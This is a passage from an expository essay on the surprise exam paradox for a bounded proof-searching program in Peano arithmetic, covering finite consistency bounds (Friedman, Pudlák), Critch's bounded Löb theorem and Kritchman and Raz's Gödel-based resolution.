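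The argument makes three assumptions. Counting the symbols in a coded proof must be formalizable in PA, which is routine. The diagonal lemma must work with a free variable, and Critch proves it for any number of them. The quotation cost must have a computable bound q that is provable in PA, and Pudlák's polynomial bound meets this requirement. The bracket convention is only for convenience. A different format changes the constants and could change the power of k, but Pudlák notes that the usual proof systems can simulate one another with at most a polynomial increase in length.

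Applying the result to PA with ¬A as an extra axiom gives a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which matters later for programs that act on proofs.

### Friedman's and Pudlák's bounds

Logicians had studied Con(k) long before this. In an unpublished 1979 manuscript, Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest proof of Con(k) has at least k^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. He asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist, and Pavel Pudlák later showed that they do for many theories, including PA.

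Friedman's lower bound uses a version of the G(j) argument above. If j is the greatest length whose quotation cost q(j) is at most k, then every proof of Con(k) has more than j symbols, up to small additive constants.

The strength of the bound depends on how much quotation lengthens a proof. Friedman recalls that he originally took quotation to square the length and used it twice, which gave a lower bound of k^¼. Using it once improves this to k^½. He now thinks that the length of the quoted proof is close to linear in the length of the original, perhaps with a logarithmic factor, which would bring the bound close to k. For k = 10¹², k^¼ is a thousand symbols and k^½ is a million.

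Pudlák published a full proof in 1986, in *On the Length of Proofs of Finitistic Consistency Statements in First Order Theories*, and a sharper bound the next year. The main results for a consistent theory T that proves its own Con(k) are:

| Shortest proof of Con(k) in T | What the result assumes |
| --- | --- |
| At least k^ε symbols | T contains Robinson arithmetic, and a program can check its axioms quickly, perhaps with a hint |
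| At least a constant times k/(log k)² | T is strong enough, and proofs may use the C-rule |
| At most polynomial in k | T is sequential and has finitely many axioms, or is a theory such as PA or set theory |
| At most a constant times k | T is sequential and has finitely many axioms, and proofs may use the C-rule |

Once a proof has established that some x has a given property, the C-rule lets it introduce a new name for such an x, which later lines can use instead of repeating the description. This seems to shorten some proofs, but Pudlák could not prove that it does. A sequential theory is, roughly, one that can code any finite sequence of its objects, which even very weak systems of arithmetic can do.

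The results also require that a proof can use the same line more than once. If every use needed its own copy, proofs could become exponentially longer. The results depend too on measuring a proof's length in symbols. The 1986 paper mentions an idea of Jan Krajíček's for bounding the number of formulas in a proof of Con(k) instead, but that lower bound is only a constant times log k.

The polynomial upper bound is more surprising, because a simulation of the search is exponentially long. Pudlák's proof replaces the simulation with a definition of truth. PA can't define truth for all its own sentences, since the diagonal lemma would turn such a definition into the liar paradox. But for each number k it can define truth for sentences of depth up to k, where depth measures how deeply the connectives and quantifiers nest. A proof of at most k symbols contains no deeper sentence, so PA can reason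 as follows:

1. Every axiom of depth at most k is true.
2. The rules of logic lead from true sentences of this depth to true sentences.
3. If every sentence with a proof of at most i symbols is true, the same holds for i + 1. We apply this k times, starting from 0.
4. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true, so it has no proof of at most k symbols.

Each part has a proof of polynomial length, and there are about k steps, so the whole proof is polynomial in k. For theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák reduces the length to linear. This is possible because a truth definition for depth d needs proofs of about d² symbols, and a contradiction of k symbols can take a form with depth only about √k, so d² is about k.

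PA has infinitely many induction axioms, so the linear bound does not cover it. The polynomial bound does, because all these axioms have the same simple form. That bound may fail for theories with other infinite lists of axioms. Pudlák shows that if a conjecture of his is true, some theories have no polynomial-length proofs of their own finite consistency statements.

### From each Con(k) to Con(PA)

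If PA is consistent, it proves Con(1), Con(2), Con(3) and so on separately, but it does not prove that Con(k) holds for every k. The separate proofs do not combine into a general one because each uses a truth definition that gets longer as k grows, and no single definition in PA covers every depth.

The same point follows from the lower bound by counting symbols. If PA had a single proof that Con(k) holds for all k, we could substitute any particular number and prove its Con(k) with about log k further symbols. For large k, this is far fewer than the k^ε symbols that Friedman's bound requires. The bound therefore implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for PA, and Pudlák remarks that it could for this reason be called the finite Gödel theorem.

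Gödel noticed in 1936 that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously, an effect now known as Gödel's speed-up theorem. For example, if we add Con(PA) to PA as an axiom, the finite consistency statement Con(k) takes only about log k symbols to prove, however long its shortest proof in PA is.

PA can also prove in about log k symbols that a proof of Con(k) exists, which is □Con(k) with the unbounded box. The proof follows Pudlák's reasoning that PA is either inconsistent, in which case it proves everything, or consistent, in which case checking all strings of up to k symbols gives a proof of Con(k).

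That doesn't give P a short proof of Con(k). PA proves □Con(k) → Con(k), since it proves Con(k), but it has no short proof of this implication. Combining one with the short proof of □Con(k) would give a proof of Con(k) below Friedman's bound. So P may have a proof that Con(k) is provable, even though every proof of Con(k) is too long for P to find.

Weaker theories probably do much worse. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) describes Pudlák's conjecture that a theory T has no polynomial proofs of the finite consistency statements for T + Con(T). Proving conjectures of this kind would settle whether P = NP, where P is a class of computations, not the student program.

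The conjectures matter for anyone who doubts PA. In *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, Chow (2018) discusses whether a mathematician like Nelson, who rejected PA, could at least accept that it has no contradiction shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. The proof would have to use a weaker system that Nelson trusted, and it would be far too long to write if the conjecture is true. The polynomial-length proof within PA would not help, because anyone who finds proofs in PA convincing presumably accepts its consistency already. The student program already reasons in PA, so only the length of the proof matters.

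Suppose N is 10¹² and, for illustration, that the shortest proof of Con(k) has k³ symbols. Then P can prove Con(k) for k up to 10,000. If we know only that quotation multiplies lengths by ten, the explicit argument shows that P can't prove Con(k) once k is more than about eleven times N, provided PA is consistent.

Neither calculation determines whether a student can prove Con(N) for its own search limit. A lower bound of k/(log k)² allows proofs shorter than k, but the polynomial upper bound for PA doesn't guarantee that one exists. Chow thought it plausible but not clear that a PA proof shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols could rule out contradictions shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. Urquhart (2018) replied to Chow's message, under the same title, by pointing to Pudlák's lower bound.

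## The announcement made to a bounded student

The unlimited student refutes the announcement because S is false if certain proofs exist, whatever their length. Instead of claiming that there is no proof that the exam is tomorrow, the teacher could predict only that this program, with its limit of N symbols, will not find one. If N is a trillion, a proof of a trillion and one symbols no longer makes her wrong. Whether she can be right depends on N and on which evenings her prediction covers.

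### Putting the student inside the announcement

The new announcement contains the complete text of P, so there is no doubt which program the teacher means. P looks for proofs of sentences that begin with "S implies", so the text of P has to mention S. The two texts cannot literally contain each other, since each would then have to be longer than the other.

The diagonal lemma removes this difficulty. Let P(x) be the student program with the number x where the code of the announcement should go. The text of P(x) is computable from x, so arithmetic has a formula A(x) for "there is an exam on one of the days from 1 to n, and P(x) will not find the proofs in question". The lemma gives a sentence S for which PA ⊢ S ↔ A(⌜S⌝). The student P is then P(⌜S⌝), so a single use of the lemma lets the announcement and the program refer to each other.

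On the evening before day i, P has the information that m ≥ i and searches for a proof of Day(i), which as before is the sentence S → (m ≥ i → m = i). F(i) is the statement that P finds one. Because P checks every string of up to N symbols, F(i) is true exactly when Day(i) has a proof of at most N symbols. PA can prove this equivalence by a general argument about exhaustive searches, and the length of that argument hardly depends on N.

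To prove F(i), the student only has to quote a proof of Day(i) and check that it has at most N symbols. A student that skipped some strings according to a complicated rule would be harder to predict, because PA would also have to show that the rule doesn't skip that proof.

If N is large enough, the limit seems to make no difference. P can use the elimination argument to refute S on Sunday evening. It can then prove that S implies an exam on Monday, that S implies an exam on Tuesday, and so on for the whole week. The announcement is false even though the student is a finite program that falls far short of logical omniscience. This conclusion is correct, but why it holds and how large N must be depend on how we read the teacher's promise.

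### A promise about every evening

Suppose the teacher means that there is no evening at all on which P will find such a proof. This is the every-evening version:

PA ⊢ S ↔ [1 ≤ m ≤ n, and for each i from 1 to n: ¬F(i)].

Refuting S takes only the first step of the elimination argument, which in a five-day week is the proof of Day(5). If that short proof fits into N symbols, F(5) is true and S is false. The student doesn't have to consider Thursday or any earlier day.

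Suppose that the proof of Day(5) has 100 symbols and that quoting a proof doubles its length. PA then proves F(5) in 200 symbols and ¬S in slightly more. A student with N = 1,000 finds the refutation on Sunday evening, and each of the sentences Day(1) to Day(5) follows from ¬S in one further step. A student with N = 150 also makes the announcement false by finding the proof of Day(5), but it cannot prove by this method that it will do so.

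The teacher could fairly object to this reading. If she gives the exam on Monday, her announcement is false because on Thursday evening, three days after the exam, P finds a proof that the exam must be on Friday if there has been none so far. In the original puzzle, her promise was only about the evening before the exam.

### A promise about the eve of the exam

The exam-eve version covers only that evening:

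PA ⊢ S ↔ [1 ≤ m ≤ n, and for each i from 1 to n: F(i) → m ≠ i].

This is the announcement that Kritchman and Raz refute by elimination, with F(i) in place of "PA proves Day(i)". The short proof of Day(5) now excludes only a Friday exam. Choosing an earlier day lets the teacher keep her word only if P has no proof for that day either. The same condition applies if she draws the day at random, accepting a small risk of Friday, and gets an earlier day.

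To see how many days P can exclude, we have to track the lengths of the proofs. Suppose that PA proves S → m ≤ i in L symbols.

1. Day(i) follows almost at once, since S and m ≥ i now leave only day i.
2. Quoting the proof of Day(i) gives a proof of F(i) with about q(L) symbols, provided that the proof of Day(i) itself has at most N symbols.
3. S implies F(i) → m ≠ i. Together with the result of line 2 and the original proof of S → m ≤ i, this gives a proof of S → m ≤ i − 1, and the next round can begin.

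Each new proof contains the old proof, of length L, and a quotation of it, of length q(L), so the new proof is slightly longer than L + q(L). If a quotation is twice as long as the text it quotes, each round roughly triples the length of the proof.

In an example with invented lengths, the proof of Day(5) has 100 symbols and each earlier day's proof is three times as long. The proofs for Thursday, Wednesday and Tuesday then have 300, 900 and 2,700 symbols. The proof of Day(1) has 8,100, and one more round gives a refutation of S with 24,300. In a thirty-day term, the proof of Day(1) has about 7 × 10¹⁵ symbols. A real announcement would have to include the text of P, so the first proof would be much longer than 100 symbols, but this only multiplies all these figures by the same factor.

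How much quotation lengthens a proof matters far more. If quoting a proof multiplies its length by ten, each round multiplies the length by eleven, and the proof of Day(1) takes about 1.5 million symbols in a five-day week and 1.6 × 10³² in a thirty-day term. If quotation squares the length, the proof takes about 10³² symbols in the five-day week. In the thirty-day term, the number of symbols has more than a billion digits.

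The unlimited student has no condition like the one in line 2, because any proof of Day(i) excludes day i, however long it is. For P, a proof of more than N symbols doesn't make F(i) true, so S doesn't exclude day i and the elimination stops there. The remaining steps don't follow without F(i), whatever their length.

Suppose the teacher knows that N is 10¹² and plans a thirty-day term. Since the proof lengths triple with each day back, P finds proofs of Day(30), Day(29) and so on back to Day(10), whose proof has about 3.5 × 10¹¹ symbols. The proof for day 9 would have slightly more than 10¹² symbols. If P had no other way to reason, an exam on any of the first nine days would fulfil the announcement, and a teacher could surprise any student by making the term long enough.

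### A refutation that does not count the days

P can also reason in a way that treats all the days alike, by adapting the earlier proof that S implies the consistency of PA + S. Critch doesn't discuss the exam, but we can derive the refutation by applying his bounded version of Löb's theorem to it.

If P had a proof of ¬S slightly shorter than N, it could add a few lines to prove any sentence of the form "if S, then ...", including Day(i) for every i. Let t be the number of symbols in these extra lines, and let k = N − t.

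1. PA ⊢ □ₖ¬S → F(i), for every i from 1 to n, because a refutation of at most k symbols leaves enough room to add Day(i).
2. PA ⊢ (S ∧ □ₖ¬S) → m ≠ i, for every i from 1 to n, by the definition of S.
3. PA ⊢ S → ¬□ₖ¬S, because S also implies that m is one of these days.

If we count a PA proof of S → A as a proof of A from S, then ¬□ₖ¬S is the finite consistency statement Con(k) for PA + S. So S implies that nobody can derive a contradiction from S in k symbols. The proof of line 3 is short because it handles all the days in one general step and contains N and n only as numerals, so its length grows only with their logarithms. The allowance t grows in the same way, because Day(i) contains S, which contains those numerals.

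A consistent theory has no such short proof of its own finite consistency, by the bounded form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The lower bounds that Pudlák reviews concern one fixed theory with a growing k, and their constants may depend on the theory. The announcement contains a numeral for N, so each search limit gives a different S and a different theory PA + S. Before we can use the theorem, we have to show that the constants don't grow as fast as N.

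Critch's theorem takes care of this because the limit is a variable in it. Let A(x) be a formula with one free variable, and let h = f(x) be a computable bound that grows faster than the cost of quoting proofs whose length is proportional to log x. The theorem is that if

PA ⊢ for all x, □ₕA(x) → A(x),

then there is a threshold K such that

PA ⊢ for all x > K, A(x).

The premise must be a single general statement with a single proof, so PA's separate proofs of □ₖA → A for each particular k are not enough. The argument in lines 1 to 3 is general in this sense because it does not rely on examining the strings that P checks.

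Let A(N) be ¬S, with the search limit N as a variable. The diagonal lemma for formulas with free variables gives the sentences S for all N together. The contrapositive of line 3 is □ₖ¬S → ¬S with k = N − t, which is the premise of the theorem. Since N − t grows almost as fast as N, it easily meets the condition on f. So there is a threshold K, and PA has a single proof that S is false for every N above K. Substituting the numeral for a particular N gives the refutation for that N. By Critch's rule for general statements, this roughly doubles the length of the fixed proof and adds about log N symbols. For large N the result is far shorter than N, so P finds it on Sunday evening, together with a proof of Day(i) for every day of the term.

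So far the threshold could depend on the number of days, but we can remove this dependence too. Let A(N) be the statement that for every n up to N, the announcement for a term of n days is false, and let f(N) be N/3. If A(N) has a proof of at most N/3 symbols, substituting a particular n gives a refutation of that announcement in at most 2N/3 symbols plus a logarithmic amount. For large N, enough symbols remain to add Day(i). The rest of the argument is unchanged, so a single threshold covers every term of up to N days. If 10¹² is above that threshold, a student with N = 10¹² can refute the announcement for a term of a trillion days, even though the same student cannot complete the elimination argument for thirty days.

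We can't drop the last day altogether for the bounded student, as we could for the unlimited one. Suppose the teacher promises an exam on some future day, however distant, and gives it on day 2ᴺ. That day's binary numeral has N + 1 digits, so its sentence Day(i) is longer than N symbols and P cannot find a proof of it. An exam this late always fulfils the exam-eve promise. If PA is consistent, it does not refute this open-ended announcement for any N.

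### How large the search limit has to be

Critch proves that a threshold exists but doesn't calculate it. The explicit lower bound for proofs of Con(k) gives an idea of its size. As before, a is the length of the proof that the diagonal sentence has the required property, and b is the length of the general argument that uses it. Both must now allow for copies of S, so they grow slowly with log N. For illustration, suppose a = 1,000, b = 5,000, j = 10,000 and quotation doubles lengths. The numeral for j has at most 126 symbols.

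With these figures, k = 2j + j + a + 4 = 31,004. If PA + S is consistent, every proof of its finite consistency statement Con(k) has more than 10,000 − 1,000 − 5,000 − 252 − 16 = 3,732 symbols. Suppose the short argument from S to Con(k) takes only 3,000 symbols. Then PA + S is inconsistent, and the reasoning behind the bound produces a contradiction of at most 31,004 symbols. If adding Day(i) takes another 996 symbols, every student with N of at least 32,000 finds a proof of Day(i) for every day.

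In the five-day week, elimination refutes S in 24,300 symbols, slightly fewer than the other refutation needs. In a six-day week it takes 72,900, while the other refutation hardly changes in length. In the thirty-day term, a student with N = 31,999 can use elimination to prove Day(i) for only the last six days. If that student had no other proofs, an exam on any of the first 24 days would fulfil the announcement. For a student with N = 32,000, no day fulfils it. The exact figures depend on the invented constants, but we should expect a sudden change of this kind, because a single refutation of S excludes all the days at once.

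The short refutation also explains why the teacher's announcement is false, even though it seems to predict only that one program will overlook something. P checks every proof up to a certain length, and it can derive anything from a contradiction. Predicting that P will fail to derive the day of the exam from S therefore means claiming that S leads to no contradiction within P's reach.

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines a mathematician called Ulphia, who has doubts about very large numbers. She finds no meaning in "PA is consistent", but she accepts statements such as "the shortest PA proof of a contradiction has more than a trillion symbols". Friedman's lower bound rules out very short PA proofs of such statements. But a contradiction in PA would also refute S, so S implies the finite consistency of PA up to k symbols, by a proof that grows only with log N. If Ulphia trusted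 a teacher who announced S to a student with a very large N, the announcement would reassure her about PA. However, S is false, so the proof gives her no reason to believe its conclusion.

### Students too limited to refute the announcement

Critch's theorem doesn't apply when N is small, and in those cases the teacher can keep her word. Assuming that PA is consistent, we can work out exactly which days are open to her.

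PA can prove or refute each F(i) by simulating the search, even if the simulation is far too long for P. So for any particular N, PA proves that S is equivalent to a list of permitted days, which are the days i for which P finds no proof of Day(i). Suppose the list is not empty, and let r be its last day.

- On the evening before day r, S leaves only day r, so PA proves Day(r). The proof has more than N symbols, since P would otherwise find it and r would not be a permitted day.
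- On the evening before any earlier day i, S still allows the exam to be on day r. PA therefore has no proof of Day(i) of any length, P cannot find one, and day i is also permitted.

The permitted days are therefore always days 1 through r. P's search stopping too early causes the surprise only when the exam is on day r. If the exam is earlier, even an observer with unlimited time could not predict it from S. Such an observer could predict an exam on day r the evening before by simulating P's whole search and seeing which days it excludes.

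The table below applies this to the five-day week, using the invented lengths from above. It assumes that no proof of Day(i) is shorter than the one from the elimination argument.

| Search limit N | Days i for which P finds a proof of Day(i) | Exam days that fulfil the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 100 | none | Monday to Friday |
| 100 to 299 | Friday | Monday to Thursday |
| 300 to 899 | Thursday, Friday | Monday to Wednesday |
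| 900 to 2,699 | Wednesday to Friday | Monday, Tuesday |
| 2,700 to 8,099 | Tuesday to Friday | Monday |
| 8,100 or more | Monday to Friday | none |

A student with N below 100 doesn't even rule out Friday. On Thursday evening, only one day is left, but the student still has no proof that the exam will be on that day. The reason may be trivial, since every proof of Day(i) has to contain Day(i), which contains S and therefore the text of P. If N is smaller than the length of that text, P cannot write down the sentence it would have to prove.

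For a student with N = 1,000, the every-evening version of the announcement is false, and the student refutes it in little more than 200 symbols. The exam-eve version is true if the exam is on Monday or Tuesday. On Sunday evening, the student can correctly exclude Thursday and Friday, because an exam on either day would break the promise. A Wednesday exam would break it too, since the student would find the 900-symbol proof of Day(3), but a proof that S excludes Wednesday has to quote that proof and takes about 2,700 symbols, which is more than N. The surprise does not result from a mistake in the student's reasoning. The student fails to predict a Tuesday exam on Monday evening because the proof has 2,700 symbols, and it fails to predict a Monday exam because no proof exists.

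For every N, PA can refute the exam-eve version of S only if no day is permitted, which means that P finds a proof of Day(i) for every i. If even one day is permitted, S is true when the exam is on that day, and PA cannot rule that day out because it has no axioms about when the exam is. P may still not find the refutation itself. With N = 10,000 in the example, it finds proofs for all five days but not the 24,300-symbol proof of ¬S.

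Other contradictory premises can be quite safe for a bounded student. In his handbook chapter, Pudlák discusses theories of this kind, of which Parikh's from 1971 were the most influential. We add three axioms about a new property, "small", to the axioms of arithmetic:

- 0 is small.
- If a number is small, the next number is small.
- A certain enormous number, a tower of twos with a height of 2¹⁰⁰, is not small.

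These axioms contradict one another, since we could count up from 0 to the enormous number. There are much faster methods than counting, but Pudlák shows that none makes a contradiction feasible to write down. A student could use the three axioms all week without reaching a contradiction, as long as N was well below 2¹⁰⁰. If the teacher had announced these axioms, P's limit would have protected P. The limit doesn't protect P from S, because the axioms about small numbers have nothing to do with P's search, whereas S becomes refutable only when P's search reaches proofs for all the days.

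### What the contradictions follow from

Let N now be much larger than P needs to find a proof of ¬S. On Sunday evening, P finds a proof that S implies an exam on Wednesday, and another that S implies no exam on Wednesday. Both implications are true because S is false, so P has not contradicted itself.

P would contradict itself only if it proved both "the exam is on Wednesday" and its negation without assuming S. If PA is consistent, it proves neither sentence, because it has no axiom about m. The bounded student's only problem is therefore with the announcement, since P takes S as a hypothesis, not an axiom, and derives ¬S. Whether P's proof of Day(3) lets it know that the exam is on Wednesday is a separate question, because P has equally good proofs for the other days.

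P also proves some things about its own week from PA alone. On Sunday evening, it can prove F(4), the statement that it will find a proof of Day(4) on Wednesday evening, by quoting a proof it has already found, as long as the quotation fits into N symbols. The prediction is correct, and if PA is consistent, PA never proves anything false about which proofs P finds, because such a proof would contradict a simulation of the search.

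Predictions of failure can be just as reliable, but they need longer proofs. If PA is consistent, P will never find a proof of "the exam is on Wednesday" from PA alone. Proving this would also show that PA has no contradiction up to slightly fewer than N symbols, because a contradiction would give P a proof of every sentence, including "the exam is on Wednesday". The lower bounds for finite consistency statements therefore apply. If quotation multiplies lengths by ten, P needs at least about N/11 symbols to prove that it will not find this proof, while it can prove F(4) in a number of symbols that hardly grows with N.

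## Whether finding a proof amounts to knowing the day

Suppose the teacher makes the exam-eve announcement to a student with a large search limit and then gives the exam on Wednesday. On Tuesday evening, P can prove from S that the exam is on Wednesday. But P has refuted S, so it can also prove from S that the exam is on any other day, including Monday, which has already passed.

It isn't obvious whether the teacher has kept her word. We could say that she has, as long as she avoids the last day, because the student had no reason to expect the exam on Wednesday in particular. We could also say that she hasn't, because every evening the student can prove that the exam is the next day. The disagreement is about whether a proof that the exam is on Wednesday counts as knowing the day when P has an equally good proof that it is on Thursday, not about which proofs P finds.

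These proofs would not help a student who had to name a single day. Dietzfelbinger (2026), in *Dismantling the Surprise Test "Paradox"*, calls it a terrible mistake to treat the intermediate results of an argument that ends in a contradiction as facts. A reader commenting on Gasarch's *Interesting Math related to the Unexpected Hanging Paradox* (2011) made a similar point about the prisoner version, saying that if the prisoner's reasoning is inconsistent, it is no problem that he can prove he will hang on each of the days.

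Kritchman and Raz agree that a proof from a contradictory announcement doesn't give knowledge. But S was supposed to express what the students will know, and it does so in terms of what they can prove. They conclude that S is a poor translation of the teacher's words and propose another.

### Requiring a single provable day

On Tuesday evening, Kritchman and Raz distinguish three possibilities:

- The students cannot prove that the exam is on Wednesday.
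- They can prove that it is on Wednesday, but they can also prove that it is on some other day.
- They can prove that it is on Wednesday, and they cannot prove this of any other day.

They argue that the last case is the only one in which it is fair to say the students know the exam is on Wednesday. The teacher's promise should therefore exclude only this case.

Let Day(i, j) be the sentence S → (m ≥ i → m = j), so that Day(i, i) is the old Day(i). For a student with no search limit, the unique-proof version is

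PA ⊢ S ↔ [1 ≤ m ≤ 5, and for each i from 1 to 5: (□Day(i) ∧ ¬□Day(i, j) for every j ≠ i) → m ≠ i].

In words, if PA proves from S that the exam is on day i, and does not prove this for any other day, then the exam is not on day i. The diagonal lemma provides this sentence in the same way as the earlier ones.

The elimination argument again begins with Friday. PA still proves Day(5) and □Day(5), which was enough to rule out Friday in the old version. Now the student must also show that PA does not prove Day(5, j) for any other day j. But by the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA can't prove of any sentence that PA does not prove it.

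Kritchman and Raz write the missing premise as Con(PA + S), the statement that PA + S is consistent. From S, the student can derive only

Con(PA + S) → m ≠ 5.

PA + S cannot prove this premise if it is consistent, so the student cannot remove the condition.

### Why two answers would mean a contradiction

This argument, as they state it, has a gap. They say that PA can prove a second answer for Thursday evening only if PA + S is inconsistent. But two answers for that evening show only that S contradicts m ≥ 5, which means that S rules out Friday. Ruling out a day is not normally a contradiction, and it is what the student is trying to do.

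We can fill the gap because PA has no axioms about m. Suppose that PA proves S → m ≠ 5.

1. PA then proves Day(5, j) for every j, because S and m ≥ 5 contradict each other. It can also prove that it has these proofs.
2. The condition for excluding Friday therefore fails. Nothing else in S excludes a Friday exam, so PA proves m = 5 → S.
3. Together with S → m ≠ 5, this gives a proof of m ≠ 5 that doesn't depend on the announcement.
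4. The same proof works with 5 in place of m, since no axiom distinguishes m from any other number. PA then proves 5 ≠ 5.

So if PA is consistent, it does not prove that S rules out Friday. It doesn't refute S either, because then it would also prove that S rules out Friday. PA + S is therefore consistent whenever PA is, and PA can prove this. The premise the student lacks amounts to just the consistency of PA.

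### Why the argument stops after Friday

On Wednesday evening, only Thursday and Friday are left. To continue the elimination, the student needs a proof of Day(4), which means proving from S alone that the exam is not on Friday. The student's only proof uses Con(PA + S) as an extra premise. S concerns what PA proves from S, so a proof with another premise doesn't count, and the next round cannot begin.

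If PA is consistent, it has no proof of Day(i) for any day before Friday, because such a proof would rule out Friday. S therefore places no restriction on the days from Monday to Thursday, and an exam on any of them makes the announcement true. For Friday, PA proves Day(5) and no other answer, so a Friday exam makes S false.

The students are right to suspect that Friday is impossible, but they cannot prove it. According to Kritchman and Raz, if the students believe that PA + S is consistent, the exam can't be on Friday, but it can be on any other day.

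A student who adds Con(PA) to the axioms can rule out Friday and, on Wednesday evening, will predict a Thursday exam. This doesn't break the teacher's promise, which was about proofs in PA. If the teacher makes a new announcement about proofs in the stronger theory, the student again cannot rule out Friday without assuming that theory is consistent.

The general argument that refuted the old announcement also fails against the new one, because the new S, unlike the old, doesn't imply its own consistency. If everything followed from the new S, no day would have a unique answer, and the restrictions in S would not apply.

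An announcement can easily fail this test. Ghari (2014) reports in *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* that Saul Kripke refuted in PA the weakened announcement that Fitch had thought consistent. If so, Fitch's formula must have required more than the plain version described earlier. A last-day exam makes the plain version true, so PA cannot refute it if PA is consistent.

Fitch's other modification passes the test but is a strange promise for a teacher to make. The teacher promises an exam with an unprovable date only "if this statement is provable". Ghari shows that this sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, like Gödel's sentence G. The teacher could therefore keep the promise without giving an exam, whereas the unique-proof version requires one.

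### How much the resolution explains

Kritchman and Raz note that the unique-proof version is equivalent to a sentence that Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses suggested in 1986 as one of several ways to read the teacher's announcement. As Dietzfelbinger summarises it, Halpern and Moses used Gödel's coding and an operator for self-reference, and found that the announcement in its full self-referential form is contradictory. They did not use the second incompleteness theorem. Kritchman and Raz instead identify a premise that the student uses without noticing, and explain why the student can't prove it.

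Gasarch found this resolution more interesting than his own view, that "surprise" is ill defined, but added that being more interesting does not make it correct. One reason to doubt it is that hardly anyone who hears about the exam worries about whether arithmetic is consistent. A student who takes consistency for granted will rule out Friday, and will then expect the exam on Thursday if it hasn't happened by Wednesday evening. Under the announcement, a Thursday exam still counts as a surprise, because the student's confidence isn't a proof in PA. The resolution is therefore convincing only if what the student knows about the exam is limited to what PA proves from S.

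Another reader of Gasarch's post suggested a version that uses knowledge instead of proof. Its counterpart to the consistency premise is the assumption that the student knows that whatever it knows is true. The same assumption fails in the knower paradox when we replace knowledge with provability in PA.

### Using the elimination argument to prove Gödel's theorem

Kritchman and Raz also give a new proof of the second incompleteness theorem that follows the student's elimination argument, with a number in place of the exam day.

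The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given number. *The Big Surprise* (2011), a popular account of the proof, starts from statements such as "It takes more than 10000 characters to specify the number 1". For a fixed length L, we call a number simple if some program of at most L bits prints it, and complex otherwise.

Gregory Chaitin showed in 1971 that if PA is consistent and L is large enough, PA never proves of any particular number that it is complex, meaning that no program shorter than L bits prints it. His argument is based on Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words" defines that integer in ten. Consider a program that goes through all PA proofs in order until it finds one showing that some number is complex, and then prints that number. The program consists of fixed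 instructions and the number L, so its length is about log L bits plus a constant, which is less than L when L is large. If it ever finds such a proof, the number it prints is therefore not complex. PA can prove this too by following the program's run, so PA is inconsistent.

However, PA can prove that a number is simple by exhibiting a short program and its run, which makes elimination possible. There are at most 2ᴸ⁺¹ programs of up to L bits, but 2ᴸ⁺¹ + 1 numbers from 0 to 2ᴸ⁺¹, so at least one of these numbers is complex. Let u be how many of them are complex.

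1. Suppose that u = 1. PA can then prove that every number in the range except one is simple. It also proves u ≥ 1, so it can conclude that the remaining number is complex. By Chaitin's theorem, this is impossible if PA is consistent.
2. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves Con(PA) → u ≥ 2.
3. Suppose, for a contradiction, that PA is consistent and proves Con(PA). It then proves u ≥ 2 without any condition.
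4. If u = 2, PA can prove that all but two of the numbers are simple, and hence that the remaining two are complex. This is again impossible, so PA proves u ≥ 3.
5. Continuing in this way, PA eventually proves that there are more complex numbers in the range than there are numbers. It is therefore inconsistent, contrary to what we supposed.

The case u = 1 corresponds to Friday. Without a proof of Con(PA), the elimination stops after this case for the same reason the student's does. Ruling out u = 2 requires a proof in PA of u ≥ 2, but PA proves only that u ≥ 2 follows from Con(PA).

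Chaitin's theorem gives no explicit example of a true sentence that PA can't prove. It shows only that some number is complex and that PA can't prove that any particular number is. Kritchman and Raz point out that the second incompleteness theorem follows directly from Gödel's original proof, because that proof gives an explicit example, but doesn't follow directly from Chaitin's simpler proof. Their elimination argument derives the second theorem from Chaitin's theorem without needing such an example.

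### The unique-proof version for a bounded student

Now let the student be P, with its limit of N symbols. Let F(i, j) mean that P finds a proof of Day(i, j), so that F(i, i) is the old F(i). The announcement becomes

PA proves that S holds if and only if 1 ≤ m ≤ 5 and, for each i from 1 to 5, if F(i) holds and F(i, j) fails for every j ≠ i, then m ≠ i.

Suppose N is large enough for P to find the short proof of Day(5). To rule out Friday, P must also show that it will find no other answer for Thursday evening.

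If PA is consistent, P finds no other answer. Suppose P found a proof of Day(5, 1), which means that S and m ≥ 5 imply an exam on Monday. PA could verify this proof to show that Friday is not the only answer, and then prove m = 5 → S. But Day(5, 1) implies that S is false if m = 5. PA would therefore prove m ≠ 5 and be inconsistent, as before.

The unlimited student gets stuck because it can't prove that there is only one answer, but PA can prove this for P by checking every string of up to N symbols. PA therefore proves that S rules out Friday, which also gives it a proof of Day(4). To use the premise that there is only one answer, P only needs a short enough proof of it.

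The counterpart of Kritchman and Raz's premise is Con(N) for PA + S, the statement that PA + S has no proof of a contradiction in at most N symbols. The bounds of Friedman and Pudlák do not settle whether this statement, or Con(N) for PA itself, has a proof of at most N symbols.

We can settle the question about Friday almost completely without these bounds. Suppose P had a proof of Day(4), so that S and m ≥ 4 imply m = 4. Then S and m ≥ 5 contradict each other, and a few more lines, with t symbols in total, give a proof of Day(5, 1). If the proof of Day(4) had at most N − t symbols, P would also find the proof of Day(5, 1), which we have just shown to be impossible if PA is consistent.

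Every proof of Day(4) therefore has more than N − t symbols. If N is 10¹² and t is 1,000, that is more than 999,999,999,000 symbols. The sentence G(j) similarly has no proof of j symbols or fewer. PA proves that S rules out Friday, but a proof short enough for P to use would make the statement false.

The known bounds don't rule out that the shortest proof of Day(4) has between N − t and N symbols. If it does, P would find it, and a Thursday exam might also break the promise. However, the methods we have for proving finite consistency give much longer proofs. Apart from this possible exception, an exam on any day from Monday to Thursday fulfils the announcement.

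In this version the teacher can use every day except the last, however large N is, whereas in the exam-eve version no day works once N passes a threshold. She can use these four days because a proof that the exam is on Wednesday no longer counts when the student can also prove that it is on another day. P's limit is not the reason, since the same four days are available with an unlimited student.

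### An observer who can search further

Suppose an observer hears the announcement made to P and has a much larger search limit, M. The observer can find a proof that S rules out Friday, and so can predict a Thursday exam on Wednesday evening. P cannot make this prediction, though it has the same axioms and information about the week.

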